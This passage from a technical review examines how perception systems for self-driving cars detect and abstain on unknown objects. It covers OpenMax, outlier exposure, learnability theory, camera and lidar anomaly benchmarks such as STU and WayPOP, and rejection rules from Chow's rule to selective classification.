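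Both depend on features that the network learned for a different purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. The Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. Zhao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to such overlap, similarly argue that measuring an object's distance to the centre of a class can't reject an unknown object that lands in the middle of a known cluster.

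Even when some of a network's features distinguish known from unknown objects, its other features may obscure the difference. Li and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis test on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using only the combinations of features that best separated known from unknown images. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to use the unknown images to choose those combinations, and the combinations that worked best for one set of unknown images made the method worse at detecting others.

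### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, combined distances with class scores in a method called OpenMax, which replaces the softmax step and adds an output for "unknown". OpenMax treats each image's raw scores for all the classes as a single point. For each class, it averages the points of the training images that the network classified correctly, measures each point's distance from that average, and fits a curve to the 20 largest distances.

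The curve comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. It is a Weibull distribution:

$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

The fit sets $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$ for each class $j$. $F_j(d)$ is near 0 for an input well within the class's usual range and near 1 for an input further out than almost any known example. Because each class has its own curve, a larger distance can still count as normal for a class whose examples vary more.

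When a new object arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and reduces the scores of the top $\alpha$ classes. The class in place $i$ keeps this share of its score:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

The amounts removed add up to the score for "unknown", and softmax then runs over all the classes plus that one. (The algorithm as printed has $1-F$ in place of $F$, which would penalise nearby objects, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

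Suppose the site cabin has scores of 9, 3 and 2, and $\alpha$ is 3. If the cabin lies far from the average vehicle, with $F = 0.95$, the "vehicle" score falls to 37% of its original value, from 9 to 3.3. If $F$ is 0.99 for "pedestrian", that score falls from 3 to 2.01. The amounts removed, 5.7 and 0.99, are added to give "unknown" a score of 6.69 and a probability of 0.95. But if the cabin lies close to the average vehicle, with $F = 0.05$, the "vehicle" score falls only to 8.7, and "vehicle" has a probability of 0.997.

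The arithmetic also depends on the scores being positive. The scaffolding poles have scores of −4, −6 and −7, and removing part of a negative score raises it. Even with every $F$ equal to 1, the probability of "vehicle" would increase from 0.84 to 0.90.

Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the OpenMax output limits open-space risk, since the accepted region can't extend indefinitely from the known examples. The guarantee applies to the space of class scores and doesn't ensure that unknown objects fall outside the accepted region. They tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 of known classes, 15,000 of unseen ones, and 15,000 artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks classify confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold. They acknowledged that unknown classes closely related to a known one could be accepted,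 so they also used a threshold to reject low-confidence inputs. Boult and colleagues later judged the techniques of the time "genuinely insufficient" for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks, in their survey *Learning and the Unknown*.

### Training with examples of the unknown

A developer can also collect images outside the class list and train the network to respond to them differently. The usual form, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the training loss:

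$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u)$$

The first term rewards correct labels on known images. In the second, $x'$ is an outlier image and $u$ gives every class the same probability, so the network learns to spread its probability evenly over outliers. Liu and colleagues instead trained the network to keep the energy of known images below one limit and the energy of outliers above another, penalising the square of any excess or shortfall.

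In their tests, training with a huge collection of web images as outliers cut the average share of unknown images let through from 51% to 8.5% with the softmax version and from 33% to 3.3% with the energy version. But the unknown images mostly showed textures, house numbers and scenes, which are easy to tell from ten classes of animals and vehicles.

The benefit of training on outliers depends on how closely they resemble the objects the system is later shown. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and gave it a third class, "unseen", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

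Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising listed classes. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced accuracy on these classes by more than 10% under changed conditions, because the network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of unusual-looking images. A car using such a network might reject more unlisted objects, such as mattresses, but fail to recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain.

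The deployed system's own recordings are a better match for what it will meet. *HOpenCls* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of such recordings on aerial images that capture many wavelengths of light and are used to map crops and land use. The method treats unlabelled images as a mixture of known and unknown classes in unknown proportions, and trains the software to separate the two without labels for the unknowns. On one difficult dataset, this raised the score for rejecting unknowns by 39% over the strongest alternative. A robotaxi fleet collects unlabelled recordings every day, but an object that turns up once in a million miles would be just as rare in them.

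### What more data cannot settle

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied whether any algorithm can learn to reject objects of unknown classes from examples of known classes alone. They used the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm gets close to the best achievable error, with high probability, once it has enough examples. They found a condition that any learnable version of the task must meet, and proved that several versions are not learnable.

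Suppose two cities have identical vans. In the first, 95 of every 100 objects with a certain van-like appearance are vans and 5 are site cabins. In the second, 30 are vans and 70 are cabins. The training set contains only vans, so it looks the same in both cities, and an algorithm learns the same rule from it. If the rule accepts these objects as vans, it makes 5 errors per hundred in the first city and 70 in the second. If it rejects them, it makes 95 errors per hundred in the first and 30 in the second. The best rule would accept them in the first city and reject them in the second, but the training set doesn't show which city the car is in, however many photographs of vans it contains.

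This argument depends on three conditions. Some unknown objects must share features with known ones, the algorithm must learn only from known classes, and it must work for every mixture of known and unknown objects that the theory allows. Training on examples of cabins would break the second condition, and a reliable estimate of how common cabins are would break the third. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice.

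Known and unknown objects may not overlap but still lie very close together. An algorithm could accept only inputs within a small distance of a training example and shrink that distance as it gets more examples. With enough examples, it can separate known from unknown objects for any fixed gap between them, but no single number of examples is enough for every possible gap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, draw a similar distinction between uniform learnability, which requires one number of examples to suffice in every case, and non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

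That is encouraging for theory, but it is less useful to a car developer, who could tell whether a training set is large enough only by knowing how closely the unknown objects resemble the listed ones.

### Unknowns that resemble a listed class

Chen and colleagues call such objects near-known unknowns. Their tests used 50 aircraft types as known classes and another 50 as unknown, and did the same with birds, with 100 species in each group. Among the unknown images to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9, they measure the share that the system accepts as known. These errors are especially dangerous because nothing indicates to a later stage, such as a planner, that the label may be wrong.

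On aircraft, a softmax threshold accepted 87% of these confident mistakes, even though it rejected 48% of the known aircraft. Averaging over all unknown images can understate the problem. On birds, the same method accepted 16% of all unknown images but 44% of the confident mistakes.

The system accepted more of its confident mistakes when it used a stronger encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Replacing the older ResNet50 with DINOv2 raised the share of confident mistakes accepted from 48% to 87%. It also raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because it used standard thresholds rather than equal rejection rates, and the ResNet50 system may have been rejecting nearly everything. It still shows that stronger features alone don't remove the problem.

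Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, checks whether the predicted class has enough evidence to claim the object. It measures four things:

- how close the object is to training examples of that class
- whether another class is about as close
- how many of the object's nearest neighbours belong to the class
- how much nearer the object is to the centre of this class than to the next one

The method uses only the weakest result, so a strong one can't make up for a failure elsewhere. It then combines this result with a measure of how far the object's features depart from the directions in which known features usually vary. An earlier method, ViM, also relies on this measure.

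To compare methods fairly, the researchers set each one to reject the same share of known images. The last four columns show the share of confident mistakes that each method accepted.

| Test | Known images rejected | Softmax | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 47% | 10% | 7% |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 24% | 85% | 44% | 36% | 34% |

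EGUR-A did best on all three tests, but its lead over ViM is small on the last two, where it accepted slightly more unknown images overall than ViM did. The second column is more worrying, because a car that declined to name 70% of the listed objects it met could drive only if its planner coped well without labels. How many rejections are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A can't separate objects whose features overlap completely. But when they showed the bird and aircraft systems pictures of textures, a very different kind of unknown, EGUR-A rejected all of them.

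### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Vaze and colleagues found a simpler way to improve rejection: train a better classifier. Across different architectures and training losses, networks that classified known images more accurately were also better at rejecting unknown ones. When they made a plain network more accurate and used its highest raw score to decide what to reject, it matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks. After they improved the leading specialised method in the same way, it was only marginally better than the plain network.

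A plausible reason is that a network that can separate hundreds of similar birds must have learned details of beaks and plumage, and those details also help to distinguish a species absent from its training data.

Li and colleagues object that such methods don't measure whether an object comes from outside the known classes. Methods based on softmax or raw scores measure how unsure the network is about which label to assign, while those based on distances in feature space measure how unusual the features are. As evidence, they used ImageNet photographs that show several known things at once. Networks are often unsure how to label these, even though every object in them may be on the list. The usual scores separated these photographs from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

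Both groups can be right, because Vaze and colleagues established a correlation over whole sets of images, and such a correlation can be strong even if the score fails on particular kinds of object. Li and colleagues also found that larger networks with more varied training reject unknowns better, but they dispute that this will solve the problem. To estimate how much information the features contain, they trained a simple linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, which a real system could not do. For the largest network they tested, even that classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on unknown classes similar to known ones, and the practical methods did worse. They call the linear classifier's error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might extract more from the same features.

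Their criticism also applies to ensembles, which train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an object may be unknown. This disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as the known classes gain examples. With unlimited data, the networks would agree on every input, including a mattress that still belonged to none of the known classes.

A more direct idea is to model how common each kind of input is among known objects and reject the rare ones. Li and colleagues show why this can fail too. Suppose that objects have a single feature, which follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for known objects, and the same curve centered on 2 for unknown objects. Values of 2 and −2 are equally rare among known objects, so a model of known objects alone gives them the same score. But a value of 2 is about 7 times as common among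 unknown objects as among known ones, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as common among known objects as among unknown ones. Recognizing that 2 is suspicious and −2 isn't requires knowing how the feature is distributed among unknown objects.

Li and colleagues want future methods to estimate directly the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is hard for driving because the estimate requires some assumption about what unknown objects look like, and they cite autonomous driving as a field where the unknowns are different each time. Their criticism is most useful as a warning against reading a rejection score as the probability that an object is unlisted.

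Recent benchmark results fit the pattern of progress on easy unknowns but little on hard ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compared 12 methods on networks trained on ImageNet, with each method set to accept 95% of known images, and averaged the results over three architectures. The paper's own method scores an object by how much it would add to the diversity of the known classes.

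| Unknown images | Let through by softmax | Let through by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 41% | 13% |
| Textures | 59% | 28% |
| Classes similar to known ones (SSB-Hard) | 81% | 76% |

Softmax confidence has been used as a rejection score since 2016. In the decade since, researchers have cut errors on plants by about two-thirds but hardly reduced errors on similar classes. The photographs used also already contain one main object, whereas a car has to find the object first.

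Nearest neighbours did best on textures but let through 89% of images from the similar classes, more than softmax did. The best method also depends on the network. Two methods that rescale a network's internal signals beat Pasarkar and Dieng's method on a ResNet but did worse on average across the three network designs. A developer who replaces the network in a car would therefore have to choose and test the rejection method again.

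## How well do current methods find unknown objects on the road?

Driving software has to pick an unknown object out of a scene where almost everything is familiar. It must also outline the object, so that the planner can calculate how much of the lane is blocked, and track it over time to measure its speed. Methods published in 2026 do this far better than those from 2025, but on the hardest tests they still miss many unknown objects and report others that don't exist.

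### Scoring pixels, objects and tracks

Most researchers treat the task as segmentation, in which the software scores every camera pixel or lidar point by how unfamiliar it looks. To measure false alarms, they lower the score threshold until the software flags 95% of the pixels on unknown objects, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags. Even a low rate can mean many false alarms, because nearly all pixels are normal. If one pixel in 2,000 belongs to an unknown object and the rate is 1%, the software flags about 20 normal pixels for each pixel on an unknown object. Average precision is more informative because it depends on the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects.

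Panoptic quality (PQ) counts whole objects, so unlike pixel scores, it shows whether the software has split one object into three or merged two into one. A predicted object is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real one is above 0.5. The IoU is the area that the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together.

$$\text{PQ} = \frac{\sum_{(p,g)\in TP} \text{IoU}(p,g)}{|TP|} \times \frac{|TP|}{|TP| + \frac{1}{2}|FP| + \frac{1}{2}|FN|}$$

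$TP$ is the set of correct predictions, each pairing a predicted object $p$ with a real one $g$. $FP$ contains the predictions that match no real object, and $FN$ contains the real objects the software missed. The left-hand factor, segmentation quality, measures how closely the outlines of correct predictions fit the real objects. The right-hand factor, recognition quality, falls with every miss and false alarm. Suppose a recording contains 10 unknown objects and the software reports 8, of which 5 are correct with an average IoU of 0.8. Recognition quality is 5/(5 + 1.5 + 2.5), or 0.56, and PQ is 0.44. Benchmarks usually multiply these values by 100.

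Tracking tests add association quality, which measures how consistently the software gives the same object the same identity.

### Objects on streets and in photographs

For Lost and Found, one of the earliest benchmarks, researchers placed objects on five streets and recorded them from a car. Fishyscapes reused some of those images and added a "Static" set of Cityscapes photographs with objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan combines photographs from the web (RoadAnomaly21) with images of objects that researchers placed on roads (RoadObstacle21). The counts below are from *WayPOP*.

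| Camera test | Origin of the unknown objects | Kinds of object | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | Placed on the road | 37 | 1,068 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (2019) | Placed on the road | 7 | 275 |
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | Pasted into photographs | 12 | 1,000 |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | Photographs from the web | 26 | 100 |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | Placed on the road | 31 | 382 |
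| WayPOP (2026) | 3D models inserted into recorded drives | About 670 | 19,665 |

Scores on the older tests are still rising. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an average precision of 69.5 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, up from 46.0 for the method it builds on. The new method's AUROC was 0.96 there and 0.987 on the pasted objects, which may be easier to detect partly because pasting leaves visible traces.

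### Drawing boxes round unknown objects

Segmentation software gives every pixel a score, but a detector that draws boxes may not draw one around an unlisted object. Many methods for unknown objects only re-score the detector's existing boxes, so they can't find objects it missed.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained the detector itself to draw boxes around unknown objects. They asked ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to add them to street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a labelled object. Because the generator sometimes replaced a car with another car instead of the requested object, a second model checked each added object and tightened its box. The trained detector has its usual classes plus one for unknown objects.

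The table compares it with an ordinary detector and with VOS, an earlier method that trains on artificial outliers but only re-scores boxes. Every box from the ordinary detector counted as a report of an unknown object, so some of its false alarms may be boxes around cars.

| Test | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector | VOS | Trained on painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 557 | 142 found, 144 false | 16 found, 17 false | 474 found, 471 false |
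| RoadAnomaly21 | 731 | 445 found, 6,772 false | 291 found, 2,359 false | 419 found, 1,222 false |
| Lost and Found | 1,928 | 553 found, 3,932 false | 334 found, 921 false | 1,245 found, 2,565 false |

On RoadObstacle21, the new detector found 85% of the objects, but half of its boxes were false. On the other two tests, it found 57% and 65%, and roughly seven in ten boxes were false. Detecting unknown objects slightly reduced its average precision on known classes, from 42.2 to 40.6.

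RoadAnomaly21 is harder partly because some of its photographs show whole flocks of sheep, while the training images had at most three painted objects each. Some of the apparent difficulty with unknown objects may also come from unfamiliar cameras and streets. When Ilyas and colleagues added Cityscapes photographs to the training set of another version of the detector, its average precision on Lost and Found rose from 29.2 to 33.5. Cityscapes and Lost and Found both come from Germany and share a camera setup.

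### Lidar and the STU benchmark

A small object may return only a few lidar points. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, built a test for this problem using a car with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar. In 68 of its 70 recordings, the team staged the scene on a quiet road. One person put out objects such as a chair or a computer monitor, two watched for traffic, and a fourth drove at no more than 50 km/h. The other two show objects the team came across on public roads. The team also checked the catch-all classes in their training data and chose test objects that did not appear there.

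A typical scan contains about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen lie on an unknown object. Methods borrowed from camera research handled this imbalance poorly. An ensemble of three networks had a respectable AUROC of 0.87 but an average precision of only 5.2%. In one scan, a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high confidence.

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) raised average precision to 15.0 with LIDO, which learns typical features for each known class and flags points that match none of them. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 61.3 with NDP. The table shows results on STU's hidden test set. The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality, which are not available for LIDO.

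| Method | Average precision | Normal points flagged at 95% recall | Unknown objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 1.0 | 81% | 26% | About 2,300 |
| Ensemble | 5.2 | 58% | 17% | About 200 |
| LIDO | 15.0 | 34% | – | – |
| NDP | 61.3 | 3.3% | 26% | About 40 |

NDP found no more objects than the crude raw-score method, but it reported about 40 false objects for every 100 real ones, which a planner could work with. The raw-score method reported 2,300, which is too many. The 26% probably understates what NDP noticed, because an object counts as found only if the outline fits well, and a few wrong points can spoil the outline of an object with only 20. Li and colleagues name imprecise boundaries as the method's main limitation.

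Most of the improvement seems to come from the training data. Li and colleagues took recorded scans, raised patches of the road surface into smooth, random bumps, and labelled the bumps as unknown. Average precision on the validation set was 2.1 when the method was trained on leftover objects from the original data, such as bins and parking meters, and 67.1 when it was trained on bumps instead. The full method, which uses both but treats the leftover objects as uncertain examples, reached 74.2. STU mostly contains small objects lying on the road, which look rather like bumps, so the method may gain less on other kinds of object. When the unknowns were catch-all classes from another dataset, its lead over the best earlier method was only 70.1 to 61.7.

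The validation results also overstate how well methods find unknown objects. NDP found 51% of these objects in the validation recordings, which researchers can use to choose their settings, but half that share in the hidden test.

Adding camera images improves detection, but false alarms remain common. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined LIDO with images from all eight cameras and raised its average precision on the validation set from 27.5 to 35.7. About 5.7 points of the gain came from the images and the rest from adapting LIDO to STU's recordings. The false-alarm rate fell from 35% to 11%. At 11%, the software wrongly flagged 20.6 million normal points in 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan, while correctly flagging some 42 points per scan on unknown objects. NDP's false-alarm rate of 1.4% on the validation set would still mean roughly 1,400 false points per scan.

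A method that does well on STU may do poorly on other datasets. Mosco and colleagues consider STU too simple, so they inserted computer models of objects into scans from three other datasets. LIDO's average precision was below 11 on all three. The nuScenes scans come from a lidar with a quarter as many beams as STU's. When they contained at most one inserted object, LIDO scored 6.8, while the ensemble it had easily beaten on STU scored 18.3.

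### WayPOP: inserted objects in real drives

*WayPOP*, from November 2026, tests outlining and tracking together, across five cameras. It uses 20 recorded Waymo drives, each cut into two clips, and includes two versions of every clip with different inserted objects. The objects come from about 670 3D models, including alligators, guitars, trampolines, dragons and asteroids, and most are around a metre across. They appear as 980 tracks, with 53,452 outlines in 21,300 images.

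The software uses the lidar data to find a suitable flat spot on the ground for each object, which stays fixed there. It then renders the object from every camera as the car drives past, matching the light and hiding the parts behind other things, and updates the lidar distances. People checked the models by eye and corrected some of the places where an object should have been partly hidden.

The benchmark compares open-set methods with open-vocabulary models, which match image regions to words supplied by the user, including "debris", "obstacle" and "lost cargo". The table gives PQ for single images, first with 3D models from a well-catalogued collection (v1), then with 3D models from a larger and more unusual one (XL).

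| Method | Family | Known classes (v1) | Unknown objects (v1) | Unknown objects (XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoDS | Open-set | 45.1 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| RbA | Open-set | 45.3 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Open-set | 46.9 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| U3HS | Open-set | 32.8 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| ODISE | Open-vocabulary | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| OpenWorldSAM | Open-vocabulary | 10.8 | 1.0 | – |
| EOV-Seg | Open-vocabulary | 25.5 | 0.7 | – |
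| FC-CLIP | Open-vocabulary | 27.5 | About 0.2 | – |
| MAFT+ | Open-vocabulary | 23.6 | 0.1 | – |

PoDS did best on unknown objects. It outlines them well once it finds them (segmentation quality 79.8), but it has trouble finding them without also reporting things that aren't there (recognition quality 43.4). The gap between the overall scores of 34.6 on unknown objects and 45.1 on known classes is only a rough guide to how much harder unknown objects are, because the known classes include road and sky.

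Four of the five open-vocabulary models found almost no unknown objects, mostly because they discard unfamiliar regions before comparing them with any words. ODISE avoids this, but its score depends heavily on the wording it is given, rising from 7.7 with the single phrase "unknown object" to 30.9 with a list of ten phrases. Its score also dropped more than that of PoDS on the collection with stranger objects, probably because fewer of those objects have recognisable names.

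Differences in training may partly explain the open-set results. PoDS, RbA and Mask2Anomaly were all trained on images with everyday objects pasted in, while U3HS, which scored far lower, was not. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pasted objects. Adding lidar distance measurements to RbA modestly raised its score for unknown objects, from 31.9 to 34.1.

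### Keeping hold of an object

In the tracking test, separate software linked the outlines from one image to the next. With all five cameras, the best combination, PoDS with a tracker called DEVA, had an association quality of 23.9 for unknown objects. Its overall tracking score, which combines association with the accuracy of the outlines, was 37.1 for unknown objects and 24.2 for known ones. The higher score doesn't show that unknown objects are easier to follow, because the inserted objects stand still and many of the known ones are moving.

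With perfect outlines and classes, DEVA's association quality for unknown objects rose to 61.6, so better segmentation alone would still leave a large error. Objects near a moving car shift quickly across the image. Between neighbouring frames of the front camera, the outlines of the same unknown object had a median IoU of only 0.15, so a tracker can't match objects by overlap alone. Trackers that compare appearance did better than one that relies mainly on motion. With outlines from PoDS, the best appearance-based tracker reached an association quality of 20.7 in the front camera, compared with 14.8 for the motion-based tracker.

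When a tracker loses an object's identity, the software has to start measuring its speed again, as Uber's did after each change of class.

### How far the tests resemble driving

All of these tests except RoadAnomaly21 rely mainly on objects that someone placed, pasted or rendered, because leaving real obstacles in busy traffic would be dangerous. Such objects can give a method the wrong cues. *WayPOP* measured this effect on a development version of its benchmark. As the lighting, occlusion and colour matching improved, RbA's score for unknown objects fell from 38.0 to 29.9 and Mask2Anomaly's from 38.4 to 24.3, while their scores on known classes barely changed. Both methods had apparently been detecting the editing as well as the object. Some traces of editing surely remain in the finished version, so even 34.6 may be too high for real debris.

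A more serious weakness is that the benchmark's unknown objects never move. In another experiment, the researchers gave the trackers this information along with perfect outlines from the front camera. DEVA's association quality rose from 59.9 to 68.4, and that of a second tracker, SAM 3.1, rose from 32.4 to 60.0. A developer tuning a system to this benchmark would therefore have good reason to assume that unknown objects stay still. Uber's software made the same assumption about objects it classed as "other". The benchmark contains no loose dogs or rolling tyres, which would expose the mistake.

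Objects treated as unknown may also have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Three of the open-set methods start from networks trained on ImageNet, which includes photographs of alligators and guitars, and open-vocabulary models learn from far larger collections. Ilyas and colleagues tested a related overlap, because 20 of the 90 kinds of object they painted into training images also occur in the tests. Removing those 20 from one detector's training images lowered its average precision on Lost and Found from 29.2 to 25.6, while removing 20 kinds that occur in none of the tests lowered it to 25.1. Variety in the training objects thus mattered more than overlap with the tests, though the experiment couldn't remove the effects of pretraining.

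Incomplete labels also distort the scores. If annotators overlook a traffic cone, detecting it counts as a false alarm. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, relabelled a set of everyday photographs and raised the number of marked unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. When they tested the same detector, their own, on nearly the same photographs with the new labels, its average recall on unknown objects fell from 48% to 39%, and the number of unknown objects it mistook for known classes rose from 104 to 308.

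Even with perfect labels, a test that measures recall would not show whether a car could stop in time. Suppose a car travels at 45 mph towards a crate that its cameras can see from 80 metres away. At ten pictures a second, it takes about 40 pictures on the way. One method finds the crate in the first 20 and another in the last 20, so both have a recall of 50%. The second method first reports the crate at 40 metres, but the car would need 42 metres to stop under the limits in Uber's 2018 software. The car also keeps moving while the data is processed. On the hardware that Mosco and colleagues used, LIDO took 38 milliseconds per scan, during which the car would travel less than a metre. An ensemble that ran its networks one after another took 861 milliseconds, or about 17 metres of travel.

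STU also doesn't test detection at the distances that matter most on a freeway. Its annotators labelled objects up to 150 metres away, but the benchmark scores only those within 50 metres, because one of the main training datasets has no labels beyond 50 metres. At 65 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop, even if it reacts at once.

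## When should a system decline to name an object, and what does declining cost?

Every method for rejecting unknown objects produces a score, and a developer has to decide which scores justify a label. Researchers use the term "abstention" for withholding the label. A system that abstains too rarely can label a mattress as a car, but abstaining too often leaves the planner with many unnamed objects. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare unknown objects are.

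### Chow's rule

Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs $d$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, naming it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of naming it is also $1-p$. Abstaining costs $d$ whatever the object turns out to be. The system should therefore abstain when $1-p > d$, which means when

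$$p < 1-d$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $d = 0.2$, where the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong label. The system then names an object only if the top probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. On a list of three classes, the top probability can't fall below a third, so a system should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than two-thirds of the penalty for a wrong label.

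The same reasoning works when some wrong labels are worse than others. Suppose an object is a vehicle with probability 0.85 and a pedestrian with probability 0.15. If calling a pedestrian a vehicle has a loss of 5, the label "vehicle" has an expected loss of 0.75. If calling a vehicle a pedestrian has a loss of 0.2, the label "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.17. Abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so the best output is "pedestrian", even though the object is probably a vehicle.

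Chow's rule fails on unknown objects because it requires the probability that the label is right, and softmax gives that probability only on the assumption that the object belongs to a listed class. If $p$ is the softmax value and $u$ is the probability that the object is unlisted, the label is right with probability $(1-u)p$. The site cabin that looked like a van had a softmax value of 0.997 for "vehicle". If 70% of objects that look like this are cabins, the label is right only about 30% of the time. The system should then abstain, but it will label the cabin a vehicle if it applies Chow's rule to the softmax value.

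Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show that no fixed softmax threshold can correct this in general. In their example, an object that resembles each of ten listed classes equally gets a softmax value of 0.1 for every class, whether it almost certainly belongs to one of them or almost certainly belongs to none, so the value can't distinguish the two cases. Leaving a class off the list also inflates the probabilities of the others, which is how the cabin's 0.3 became 0.997. The best rule checks for that inflation, so it can reject an object because its softmax value is too high.

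### Choosing an error rate instead of a cost

Someone also has to choose $d$. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that anyone could set meaningful costs for disengaging an autopilot. They propose choosing an acceptable error rate instead and letting the system name as many objects as it can without exceeding that rate. In this approach, called selective classification, coverage is the share of inputs that the system labels, and selective risk is the error rate among those it labels.

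Their method takes a trained network and a set of labelled images not used in training. It sorts the images by softmax confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. From the errors above that threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is within the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. The final threshold meets the target with a probability of 99.9%. The table shows results for small photographs in ten classes, where the network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it labelled every image.

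| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

To reach the 1% target, the system declined to label about 21% of the images. Judging by the overall error rate, it would have labelled roughly three-quarters of those correctly.

The network was right about 93% of the images, so with a perfect ranking it could have labelled that many without error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines the gap between real systems and this ideal. Part of the gap comes from inputs that are ambiguous to anyone, and part from networks ranking their answers badly. Engineers often try to improve abstention by recalibrating confidence, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The paper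 shows that the usual ways of doing this hardly help, because they rescale the scores and rarely change their order. A system that declines the lowest-ranked fifth of its inputs will decline almost the same ones after recalibration.

The score used to rank images can change which ones a system declines to label. Geifman and El-Yaniv had a network label only 60% of the images in ImageNet. Its error rate on those images was 10% when they ranked images by softmax score, and more than 20% when they ranked them by how much the answer varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

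A system cannot always achieve a very low error rate by declining some inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked when a system could guarantee no errors on the inputs it accepts. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and declines any input on which those rules disagree. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of inputs it declines shrinks as the training data grows. But there are infinitely many linear classifiers, and for these they found a case in which any system with this guarantee has to decline everything. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct for every input. A rule that can answer only "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist" is wrong about a mattress, and if all the rules that fit the training data answer "car", the system accepts that label.

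Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee likewise covers only inputs like those in the labelled set. Suppose that 1% of the objects a system encounters are unlisted and that half of these pass the threshold set for a 1% error rate. Out of 10,000 objects, the system names about 7,780 listed ones, with 72 errors, and 50 unlisted ones, all wrongly. Its error rate is about 1.6%, and tests on the labelled set would not reveal the increase.

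### One rule for both kinds of mistake

A system can name a listed object wrongly or give a listed name to an unlisted object. Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best rule for limiting both, and Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reached a similar one from a slightly different starting point. In both, the system abstains when

$$r(x) + w\,g(x) > t$$

Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the best label is wrong if the object is on the list. The ratio $g(x)$ is how common such an input is among unlisted objects divided by how common it is among listed ones. The weight $w$ sets how much the ratio counts, and $t$ is the threshold. When $w$ is 0, this is Chow's rule.

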